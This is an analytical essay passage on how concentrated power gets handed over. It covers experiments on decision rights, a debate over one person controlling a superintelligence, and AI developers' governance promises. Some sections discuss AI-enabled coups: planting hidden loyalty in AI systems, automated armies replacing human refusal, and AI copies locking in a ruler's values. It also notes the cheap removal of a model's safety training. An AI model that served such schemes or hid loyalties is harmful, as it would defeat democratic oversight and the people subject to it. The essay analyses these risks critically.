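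Between 30% and 50% of the players without control, depending on the version, made no effort to search, although a small effort would almost always have been worthwhile. If citizens respond the same way, a ruler may mistake the passivity his own control has caused for evidence that they are not ready to govern. Sun's plan for a period of tutelage would be vulnerable to this error.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this preference more directly. Principals stated the minimum effort an agent would have to promise before they would hand over a decision. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive. The same people later valued the two options as plain lotteries, with no control attached. The lottery from giving up control was worth about 17% more on average, so people had demanded a premium for letting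 somebody else decide. A large majority of participants valued control for its own sake.

That does not mean they wanted power over others. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate the desire for power from the desires for independence and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. If rulers are similar, guarantees that leave them less dependent on their successors may do more to persuade them to hand over power than appeals to modesty would. However, people who compete for high office may want power more than the average participant does.

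Samuel Bendahan and co-authors studied how people use power in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015). They had some participants act as leaders and divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders did this more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated rounds, and many broke standards of good leadership they had endorsed earlier. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone, though 240 participants is a small sample for a finding about power and testosterone combined.

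These experiments show that people can hold on to control or misuse it without fear or a large reward. They are much less useful for predicting what a ruler would do. *The Lure of Authority* drew most of its 504 participants from students in Zurich, who earned about $35 on average for an hour or so. None of them risked prison or could expect a place in history for giving up control. A ruler also has advisers, enemies and an army to consider, and has usually spent years seeking the office. The 40% who gave up control in Zurich therefore cannot be used to estimate the chance that a victorious reformer would do the same.

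## What advanced AI changes

Every ruler discussed so far depended on people who could refuse to obey. Rulers also grew old, struggled to make believable promises, and usually had to take from one group to give to another. Advanced AI could change all of this, so past revolutions and handovers may be a poor guide to what a company or government with a decisive lead in AI would do.

### People who can refuse

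Dictators need supporters to run the state and put down revolts, and those supporters can desert. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a ruler would not need them if AI systems trained to follow his orders made up his army, police and civil service. Drones and robots could then suppress an uprising that human soldiers might have joined.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who wrote its article on extreme power concentration, says labour gives people bargaining power that nobody can take from them, because a government can lock up a worker but can't seize his ability to work. If AI could do every job, this bargaining power would disappear, and money would buy power more easily. Today, a billionaire who wants more done has to find people with the right skills, persuade them, and manage an organisation that becomes less efficient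 beyond a certain size. With AI, he could buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI.

80,000 Hours also says that governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work harder and pay more tax, and that this reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most government revenue.

*AI-enabled coups*, a report from Forethought, where Hadshar works, warns that a few people could stage a coup even in an established democracy. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves, hide loyalty to themselves in AI systems that other people use, or keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves. They might not need to automate a whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the other troops not to intervene.

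Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, in which an elite shares power only because the poor can occasionally revolt, suggests how much citizens could lose. Suppose the poor in the invented country from earlier have one last chance to revolt, just before the elite's automated army is ready. For each of them, a year of transfers followed by none would be worth a steady income of 10.4, compared with 12 after a revolution, so the elite would have to offer the vote. But the elite could later use the army to take the vote back, so the vote would be worth little unless the voters also controlled the army.

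When people can no longer check power by refusing to cooperate, concentrating it becomes both more necessary and more dangerous. A dispersed movement that relies on strikes and desertions has almost no chance against an automated army, and in the simple model the concentrated route does better once that chance drops below about 8%. But this assumes that a victorious reformer has a 10% chance of handing over control. If he no longer needs anyone's cooperation either, and his chance of handing over control falls to 2%, the concentrated route succeeds only 1.4% of the time. The dispersed route would then be better even if its chance of winning were as low as 1.6%.

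All of this depends on automation being nearly complete. As long as a regime needs people to repair its power stations or make its chips, those people can refuse. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI may never become capable enough to replace these workers, and that people may hesitate to seize power with systems that could turn on them. Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, which would partly replace human refusal, but this safeguard would be only as reliable as the people doing the training.

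### Death and decay

Chinese families got their plots back only after Mao died, and Spain held free elections within two years of Franco's death. But a government run by AI could keep a dead ruler's values in force. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. They compare this to how scriptures and constitutions help religions and states survive for centuries. AI could also search surveillance data for dissidents, and future technology might let believers make it harder for themselves or their children to change their minds.

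A sincere reformer would benefit too. In the earlier example, his aim had a 36% chance of surviving a 20-year wait. If AI cut the yearly risk of losing it from 5% to 0.1%, the chance would be 98%. But a hostile ruler's aims would become just as durable, with about a 61% chance of surviving for 500 years. Whether this durability makes concentration safer depends almost entirely on who holds power at the start. It also removes the main remedy for a bad choice of ruler.

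Regimes also fall to stronger neighbours. A regime that never updated its AI system would gradually be left with outdated AI, and a rival with newer systems might defeat it. Freezing values this way is therefore safest for a regime without rivals, such as the single world power that 80,000 Hours warns about.

### Promises that a ruler cannot break

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could help solve the commitment problem. Two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies and let each other verify it, or they could rely on "treaty bots", AI systems that a third party runs to enforce an agreement on both sides.

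A reformer could use the same method for a handover. He could have his automated army programmed to obey an elected assembly from a stated date, and let his opponents inspect the programming. If the programming worked as promised, he could not take power back after that date, because the army would no longer obey him. He could also bind himself to leave landowners the rest of their land, which would give them less reason to fight early. Binding promises could therefore make him more likely both to win and to hand over power.

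But a ruler could also use the same tools to bind the army to himself permanently, or to make a threat that nobody could call off. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a commitment to retaliate against an attack even when doing so would harm the retaliating country. They also warn that some agreements might stay in force after every party regretted them.

A ruler also has to want to make the promise, and he has little reason to once he needs nothing from anyone, so other people must demand it while he still needs their help. They may have to do this early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could seize power with AI of intermediate ability, before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists. Those people would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance. Binding promises make concentration safer if the parties agree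 on them in time, but more dangerous if only the winner can make them.

### When generosity is cheap

Land reformers had to take estates from people who would fight to keep them, but AI could make redistribution much less painful. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, a ruler who gave away 1% of it would give away ten times what the world produces today. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people could then live better than the richest do now, if the powerful allowed it. It also accepts that a ruler certain of staying in power would have less reason to torture dissidents.

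People often fail to be generous even when it is cheap. Hadshar points out that rich countries let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them very little. She also imagines elections in which candidates compete to offer the largest handouts while a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and people accept this because they are getting richer.

Abundance therefore makes concentrated power safer for living standards but does much less to ensure that control is shared. A ruler can provide for everyone without becoming poorer, but he can't let voters overrule him and keep final authority. Abundance would make leaving office easier by letting him stay rich afterward, but it would do nothing to persuade a ruler who wants to stay because he thinks he knows best.

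### The 2026 exchange on one-person control

In 2026, Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it debated on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, whether people could tolerate a world in which one person controlled a superintelligence. For about a month they exchanged private drafts, each revising in response to the other. They still disagreed when they published *How risky would it be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) after about ten rounds.

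Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, or that it followed human morality instead of anyone's orders. If neither happens, they disagree about whether an obedient superintelligence in the hands of one or a few people would be worse than powerful AI in the hands of many.

Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that competition and fear have made rulers worse. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured and killed. His courtiers also flattered him, so he made terrible mistakes. A longer version of Herd's argument, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (Herd, 2026), gives a Soviet example. A regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that later production collapsed, and killed himself in disgrace. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

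A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and could get honest advice on anything. Herd expects such a ruler to behave better and, over decades or centuries, to become a better person. In his words, "secure power probably purifies". He puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1–10%, mainly because a sadist might take control.

Cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse the less those people can resist. His example is King Leopold II, who was good to Belgians while his agents brutalised the Congolese. Herd can answer that Leopold wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with superintelligence would need nobody's labour. Cousin_it replies that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and this did not protect them. Even a well-meaning ruler might impose his religion or ideology on everyone. Cousin_it doubts that a wise AI adviser would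 prevent this, because rulers prefer advisers who agree with them. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic, an AI company, not let its AI restrict what the government does. He thinks several competing rulers would be worse than one, since any who spent resources on ordinary people would fall behind.

### Which premises are guesses

| Premise | Who relies on it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Complete security makes rulers kinder | Herd | A psychological guess, since no ruler has ever been completely secure |
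| Most powerful people wish others more good than harm | Herd | A psychological estimate from indirect evidence |
| A secure ruler would listen to honest criticism | Herd | A psychological guess |
| A ruler would insist on an AI that flatters him | cousin_it | A psychological guess based on past rulers |
| People with less power to resist get worse treatment | cousin_it | A historical generalisation from selected cases |
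| Some new weapon will eventually beat every defence | Herd | A technical forecast |
| Defences will keep up with new weapons | cousin_it | A technical forecast |

Herd repeatedly says he is unsure, but he also calls his uncertainty "relatively well-calibrated". He can't know that, because testing calibration means comparing forecasts with outcomes, and nobody has ever held this kind of power. He gives no comparable estimate of the risk of spreading powerful AI widely, so we can't conclude from his 1–10% estimate alone that concentration is safer.

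Herd's claim that rulers improve is the weakest part of his case. One commenter on the debate objected that comfort tends to make people complacent, and that a three-year-old who got everything he asked for and never faced a difficulty he hadn't chosen probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult. Even if the ruler did want to improve, his AI could steer him towards Confucianism or Scientology as easily as towards Herd's own ideals. The experiments described earlier, in which people who had nothing to fear misused power, also count slightly against Herd.

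Herd answered that the ruler only has to care about other people slightly more than he wants them to suffer, and then tell his AI to make their lives better. This is a stronger argument than one that requires the ruler to improve, because it assumes much less. Herd thinks that probably under 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, though he accepts that such people are over-represented among the powerful.

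A commenter on Herd's longer essay called the argument wishful thinking. The commenter wrote that people who hurt others for profit or pleasure are bad people, even if they would never harm themselves to do it. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter when an AI could produce almost anything. That answers the objection for material goods, but obedience and status would stay scarce, and a ruler who craved them could get them only from other people.

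Herd also thinks a secure ruler is unlikely to commit himself permanently to one set of values, because that would mean giving up freedom. This is reassuring about lock-in, but he might also refuse a binding handover of power for the same reason. If Herd is right, the ruler might treat people well for centuries without ever letting them overrule him, which would fail to redistribute control. Herd would still count this as a good outcome, though he says it would be much better if some democratic process directed whoever controlled the AI.

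### Whether spreading AI invites attack

Herd's case against spreading superintelligence relies less on psychology. If many people had AI that could invent weapons or build still stronger AI, a single vicious owner could launch an attack that nobody could stop. Suppose each owner had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year would be about 1% with ten owners and 63% with a thousand. Preventing such attacks might require watching everyone who had a laboratory or enough computing power, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was supposed to avoid.

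Cousin_it replies that defences improve too. One person's AI could design a virus, but another person's AI could find the cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drones. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes the same point with guns, which give their inventor little power if other people can have them too. In the example above, defences that stopped 99.9% of attacks would reduce the yearly risk from a thousand owners to about 0.1%.

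This reply holds for some weapons better than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper to build than to stop, and an engineered virus could spread before anyone had made enough of the cure. A single kind of attack that defenders cannot stop would be enough for Herd's argument, so cousin_it's reply depends on adequate defences against every kind. Cousin_it concedes that someone might invent such a weapon, but considers the danger from an all-powerful ruler more certain.

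He also cites India, where famines killed millions under British rule but not after independence. The economist Amartya Sen attributed much of this change to elections and a free press. But independent India gave its citizens votes, not the means to build weapons, so the example better supports spreading control over governments than giving everyone a superintelligence.

A commenter on the debate observed that AI companies already sell access to powerful systems while restricting dangerous uses. Many people could use a superintelligence in this way without being able to make it build a plague. Control would then depend on who set the restrictions, and the commenter wanted that choice to be more democratic. Herd doesn't want to restrict today's openly available models. His argument concerns AI that could take over the world or rapidly create AI that could.

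### Power that nobody agreed to

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that being free means not living at another person's mercy, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, an AI project that gained enough power to overrule every country would wrong people even if it went on to make them rich. Persuading people, or earning money by selling them things they want, gives them a chance to refuse, but a project that suddenly gained this much power would make their refusal irrelevant.

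Some critics compare such a project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Power could plausibly corrupt people without any magic. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can criticise or abandon them, and someone who needs nobody loses that pressure. This is the opposite of Herd's guess, since security would remove one cause of good behaviour along with the causes of bad behaviour. It is also a psychological guess about a situation that nobody has been in.

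Depriving people of a say is a serious wrong, but it might be the lesser wrong if the alternative really were extinction. A broad international project would be more legitimate than a single company's if citizens had agreed to it, but they would have little time to agree if AI improved very quickly. The objection that people are deprived of a say is most useful as a test of the people who propose concentrating power. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with taking such power is unlikely to look hard for an alternative or to hand the power over later.

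### Whether concentration is unavoidable

Some people think this dispute comes too late, because superintelligence will concentrate power whatever anyone prefers. They argue that once it exists, its goals and limits will determine who has power, so whoever chooses those goals already holds all the power. By default, this will be the developers. If the developers tell their government, it will take over. If they organise a public vote instead, the government may subvert it, and no known voting method reliably turns the wishes of billions of people into a good set of goals. On this view, asking developers to make AI loyal to humanity is no different from letting them make it loyal to themselves and hoping they are kind.

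Choosing a system's goals once is different from controlling it afterwards. General MacArthur's staff drafted Japan's constitution, but Japanese voters could then choose governments without the staff's permission. An AI loyal to its developers would follow them when they changed their minds, but an AI loyal to a constitution they could not alter would not. The developers would still have had enormous power when they chose the AI's goals, and that power would be temporary only if outsiders could check that they had not hidden a way to regain control.

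The argument also treats everyone making the choice as a single actor. A project might need approval from its engineers, several governments and the firms that supply its chips, and any of them could insist on a say in its goals. Even selfish parties might accept goals that served everyone, for fear that the others would unite against them. This works only if the parties know what the project is doing. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that secret development increases both the risk of concentrated power and the risk that people lose control of AI.

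Poor voting methods are a weaker objection than they seem, because a flawed vote can produce bad goals and still spread control, as long as people can vote again. A flawed vote becomes disastrous if the first result is permanent, which is a reason to keep the goals open to change.

Several powerful systems might also coexist. If three companies or countries had AI of similar strength, none of them could settle everyone's future by choosing its own system's goals. Herd doubts that this would last, because he expects the leader to sabotage its rivals, and he thinks the United States and China are the only near-equals likely to survive. 80,000 Hours thinks AI might not speed up its own development enough to give anyone a lasting lead. The argument would also be wrong if nobody learned how to give a superintelligence reliable goals, because its makers would lose control of it and so would not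 hold all the power.

The claim that concentration is unavoidable depends on one project getting far ahead, a few people choosing its system's goals without anyone else's consent, and nobody being able to revise those goals later. If all three hold, the conclusion follows. Each is still uncertain, and people can influence at least the last two.

### What would favour each side

The gap between the leading AI developers is the easiest thing to track. If it widened as AI took over more of the research, concentration would look harder to avoid. Several coexisting systems would look more realistic if followers kept catching up within months.

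Researchers could test Herd's strongest argument by running separate trials of attack and defence in biology, computer security and drones. Averaging the results across fields would be misleading, because a single field in which weaker attackers regularly beat stronger defenders would support him. Cousin_it would be right only if defenders kept winning in every field as the attackers' AI improved.

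The fewer people an army, a police force or a data centre needs, the less it matters if people refuse to cooperate. If a few loyal operators could do work that once took thousands, history would be a less reliable guide, and there would be less reason to trust a reformer's promise to share power later.

Psychological evidence will be harder to get, but researchers could gather some before superintelligence arrives. They could study whether heads of government and company founders choose AI advisers that contradict them, and whether they keep using them after a public failure. They could also compare rulers who became more secure for reasons outside their control, such as the death of a rival, with similar rulers who did not. Herd's guess would gain support if the more secure rulers freed prisoners and tolerated critics, while cousin_it's would gain support if they just stopped listening.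 Neither result would show what a person would do after centuries of complete security.

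## What AI developers, governments and theorists propose

Plans to gain a lead in AI first and share it later go back at least to 2004. Other plans would spread AI widely from the beginning. Developers in both camps have made public promises about how they would use their power, and enough time has passed to check whether they kept some of them.

### Lead first, share later

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that the programmers of the first superintelligence had no right to impose their own morality on everyone else and might get it badly wrong. He proposed that they program the AI to work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that extrapolated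 his wishes would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this for all of humanity, acting where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and holding back where they conflicted.

One of his reasons was that if every project planned to build in the same goal, people would have less cause to fight over which one finished first.

Nobody could overrule the AI if it predicted people's wishes wrongly, so this would not be a handover. Yudkowsky considered letting one person preview the outcome and veto it, but that would have given everyone else no extra say. Even if the AI calculated that people would want to govern themselves, and let them, they would have had no chance to reject the calculation that gave them control.

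Yudkowsky later decided that this was too hard for a first attempt. Instead, the first powerful AI should perform what he and others call a "pivotal act", one limited task that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His usual example, repeated in *AGI Ruin* (2022), is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI developers depend on. He says he would not choose this act himself. Humanity could then take its time over harder questions, including how to share control, but until it had answered them, everyone would have to trust a project that had just overruled every government.

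The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a project planning to shut down its rivals by force gives them a reason to race or arm themselves, and makes it hard for anyone to cooperate with it. Its own staff would also have trouble trusting colleagues who were prepared to impose their judgement on the world. Critch agreed that somebody might have to stop dangerous AI projects, but thought many institutions could do this together. For example, researchers could demonstrate the danger, and governments could pass and enforce laws.

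Critch's point about rivals has some historical support, since landowners who expect a reformer to become unstoppable have the same reason to fight early. The point is weaker against a project that keeps its plan secret. The main disagreement is about how soon a second dangerous system would follow the first. If it would follow within months, new laws might come too late. If it would take years, Critch's route is clearly better, because it doesn't require trusting anyone with the power to overrule everyone else.

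### A coalition of democracies

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead, which might be temporary, to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei expected that as more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would find they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same offer.

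Power is less concentrated in a coalition whose members can each refuse to go along than in a single project. But if one member owned most of the data centres, its allies would depend on it too. Countries outside the coalition would face a commitment problem, because they would give up competing in return for benefits that the coalition could later withdraw. Amodei's 2024 plan sets no date for sharing control and gives nobody the power to insist on it.

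He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States began giving other countries civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they still have their weapons. Other countries therefore gained assets, in the form of reactors, but no say over the bombs. Sharing the technology also spread some of the danger when India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

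The United States had made a more generous offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once its controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

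Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that any plan of this kind can work. He argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that centralised means may never lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. He also objects to Amodei's speculation that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to what they think people should be rewarded for. Barak thinks this looks close to a benevolent dictatorship, although he notes that Amodei was very unsure about it. Barak accepts that AI is dangerous and works on AI safety himself, but he points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, as the United States did while hunting actual Soviet spies in the 1950s.

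Amodei has since written more about how those in the lead might misuse their power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wants democracies to stay ahead, but he would forbid them to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He also counts AI companies among those who might seize power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. These measures would put more checks on whoever is ahead, and would start before anyone had a decisive lead.

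### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, used to think the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AI was to make sure good people built it first. In 2025, he renounced this view in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

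Kokotajlo expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months. A few dozen people would know about it, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would make the important decisions. He argues that even executives with bad intentions would want to tell the president early, because a president who was already involved would treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

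If the AI then did what its makers wanted, they would have unprecedented power. Kokotajlo hopes they would share it democratically, but he explains why decent people might not. They would have made reckless decisions in a hurry and might expect to stand trial once they gave up power, so they might ask their AI how to avoid that. Kautsky's account of civil war similarly suggested that rulers who have harmed many people dare not step down.

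To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a well-meaning group that finished first would have a 50% chance of handing over control, and its rivals a 10% chance. If public support raised the group's chance of finishing first from 30% to 50%, the total chance of a handover would rise from 22% to 30%. But if temptation lowered the group's chance of handing over control to 20%, the same support would raise the total only from 13% to 15%. Working to prevent anyone from getting so far ahead would then make more sense than supporting the group.

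Kokotajlo changed his mind about secrecy too. He had worried that announcing progress would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race as hard as they can anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants the public to know what the newest systems can do and outside scientists to study them, but he wants the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) kept from terrorists. He concedes that the same few people would still make the decisions, though their critics would be better informed, and says he is not confident about any of this.

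### Spreading AI from the start

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2026 that AI should be widely distributed. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'*, he objected to the idea that only "an extreme concentration of power" can keep people safe from AI. He wants everyone to have superintelligence, and predicts that people would use it to start small businesses without raising much money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar argument in June, when his company filed to go public. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that he wanted AI to be broadly distributed instead of controlled by a handful of companies or governments.

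Both men run companies that would gain customers if more people used AI. That doesn't make them wrong, but they mainly propose to distribute the use of AI. Customers have no say in what the company builds next, and the company can change the terms. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

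Publishing a model's weights, as Meta has often done, gives users more independence, because the developer cannot take the model back. But the developer still decides whether to publish the next model's weights, and Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes.

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, wants to spread the ability to do research. Training a new leading model costs billions of dollars, and the universities that made many of the original discoveries have little access to the systems built on them. He proposes a research commons, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies, in which scientists from many institutions would share computing power, leading models and staff. He admits that its budget could not match those of the largest companies, but hopes that having less money would push researchers towards methods those companies overlook. He cites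 the internet as a precedent, since it stayed open because particular engineers chose protocols that anyone could use without permission.

The main reply is that dangerous abilities would spread along with useful ones. Amodei has warned that developers find it harder to control a model once they have released its weights. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Konwinski's precedent, the early internet, is weakest for the most dangerous abilities, because nobody could have used it to design a virus that kills people.

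Konwinski takes the danger seriously and accepts some limits on openness. He thinks more independent researchers would find more mistakes, as they have in medicine and aviation. A commons could let them study powerful models without publishing the weights. But a person or committee would have to decide who could join and what they could work on, and would then hold some of the power that Konwinski objects to. A public body with several funders would at least be harder for one person to control than a private laboratory.

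### OpenAI's founding promises

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founders wanted AI to be as widely and evenly distributed as possible. By 2017 they had concluded that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power. Elon Musk, a founder and the main donor, wanted to own a majority of the shares and be chief executive. He wrote that he would have control at first but that this would soon change.

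Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, replied by email that the arrangement would give Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. They wrote that they had started OpenAI partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to build a structure that would let him become a dictator if he chose to. They did not claim that he wanted to be one. Musk gave up on the negotiations and left the board in early 2018.

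OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, says the company's primary duty is to humanity. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that would "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified. Humanity as a whole could not sue, so only the nonprofit's directors and the state attorneys general who supervise charities had a clear right to enforce the charter.

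OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars. It capped investors' returns, with first-round investors limited to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit would control the company and receive everything above the cap.

The board used that control in November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. He returned within five days, and three of those four directors left the board. An outside law firm later found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that his conduct had not required his removal.

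The directors of OpenAI, like Árbenz in his last days as president, still held office but had lost the support of the people who carried out their orders. The employees had shown that they could check power by refusing to cooperate, but they used this ability to defend the chief executive against the directors, who were meant to restrain him. Many of the employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

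In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the rest in October. The restructuring made the for-profit arm a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a public purpose against its shareholders' interests, and removed the cap on investors' returns. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. But huge returns are less likely in a crowded market, so the cap would have cost investors less there and mattered most if OpenAI had come to dominate.

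The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still has considerable formal powers. CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), a Chinese financial report from July, describes special shares that let the foundation choose almost the whole board, even if it sells its ordinary shares. The foundation also has the final say on safety and security. California's attorney general attached strict conditions to the restructuring and was investigating the company in July. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people were responsible for enforcing the mission and overseeing the business.

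The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to its latest tax filing, which the *New York Times* covered in a December report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, but it had received most of its wealth only in October, so that figure is a poor guide to its future giving. Even if it gave away everything, the recipients would gain assets but no say over OpenAI's AI.

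Musk, who had started a competing AI company in 2023, sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. He also sought up to $134 billion according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), or $150 billion according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

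The jurors answered questions only about the deadline, as The Decoder notes, so the case never settled whether OpenAI had broken its promises. OpenAI's lawyers also told the court that Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit company as long as he controlled it. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the world's richest men, could not get a ruling on the company's promises, so ordinary people have little chance of getting one. The attorneys general remain the outsiders best placed to enforce OpenAI's remaining promises.

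### Anthropic's pause pledge

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety standards for them. Anthropic's board could enforce this pledge but could also change it.

Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and its new policy no longer required it to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped on their own, the least careful ones would set the pace. This may well be true, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and people who trusted the original pledge had reason to think it took competition into account. The remaining commitment applies mainly when Anthropic is far ahead, which is also when outsiders would have the least power to enforce it.

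OpenAI and Anthropic both cited their rivals' strength when they loosened these promises. Competition between developers prevents any one of them from deciding everything, but it also makes it harder for them to keep promises that put them at a disadvantage. A single dominant developer would face less of that pressure, but fewer people could make it keep its promises.

On the day Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise is broader than the February policy because it has no exception for a company without a lead, but Amodei and his colleagues will decide when they are confident.

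The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold them to it. Its five trustees jointly vote a single share that pays them nothing, so they have no financial reason to favour profit. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains how they share control with the founders, who hold 50.1% of the shareholder vote. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, including the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, therefore doubts that the trustees could always remove a majority of the board.

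The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who worries that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. OpenAI's 2023 crisis makes such an alliance easy to imagine, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which may weaken their financial motive but doesn't change their voting power.

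According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special shares are gone, the company's directors will serve three-year terms that end in different years. This would slow down both a hostile buyer trying to take over the board and shareholders trying to replace a board they thought had abandoned its mission.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

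On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to work with an outside auditor and to put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

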